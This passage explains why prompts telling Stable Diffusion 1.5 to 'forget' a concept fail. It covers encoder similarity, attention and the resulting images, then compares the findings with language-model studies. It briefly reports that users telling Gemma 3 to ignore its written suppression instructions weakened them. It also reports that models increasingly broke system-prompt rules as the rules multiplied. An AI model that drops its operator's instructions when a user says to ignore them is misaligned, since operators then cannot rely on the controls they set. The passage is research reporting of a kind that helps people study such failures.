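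The researchers traced the failure through Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the text encoder to the finished images. For ten concepts, adding the instruction to forget lowered the similarity between the encoded prompt and the concept by only 0.045, leaving it about as similar as a control prompt that just repeated the concept. Deleting the concept's own words lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" didn't lower it at all. During denoising, the instruction received some attention, but the concept kept nearly all the attention it had received without the instruction. The finished images matched the concept as well as they had without the instruction.

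The request was contradictory, however, because its second sentence asked for what the first ruled out. Zhang and colleagues also prompted the model for an image that doesn't rely on any information or style associated with Van Gogh, and it still drew on his work. But that prompt named nothing else to draw, so a fairer one would ask for a café at night without Van Gogh's style. The researchers' explanation also applies mainly to encoders like this one, which learned to match captions with pictures and had little reason to treat "forget" as a command. Newer image models with other encoders still handle negation poorly, so the encoder is probably only part of the cause.

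Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, and other evidence shows that the contrast is a matter of degree. In the tests on Gemma 3, written instructions could suppress a concept well but lost much of their effect when users told the model to ignore them. When Mu and colleagues added lists of banned words to system prompts, models failed much more often, even after training meant to help them follow such prompts. As they increased the number of rules in a system prompt from 1 to 20, the success rates of all five commercial and open models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell toward zero.
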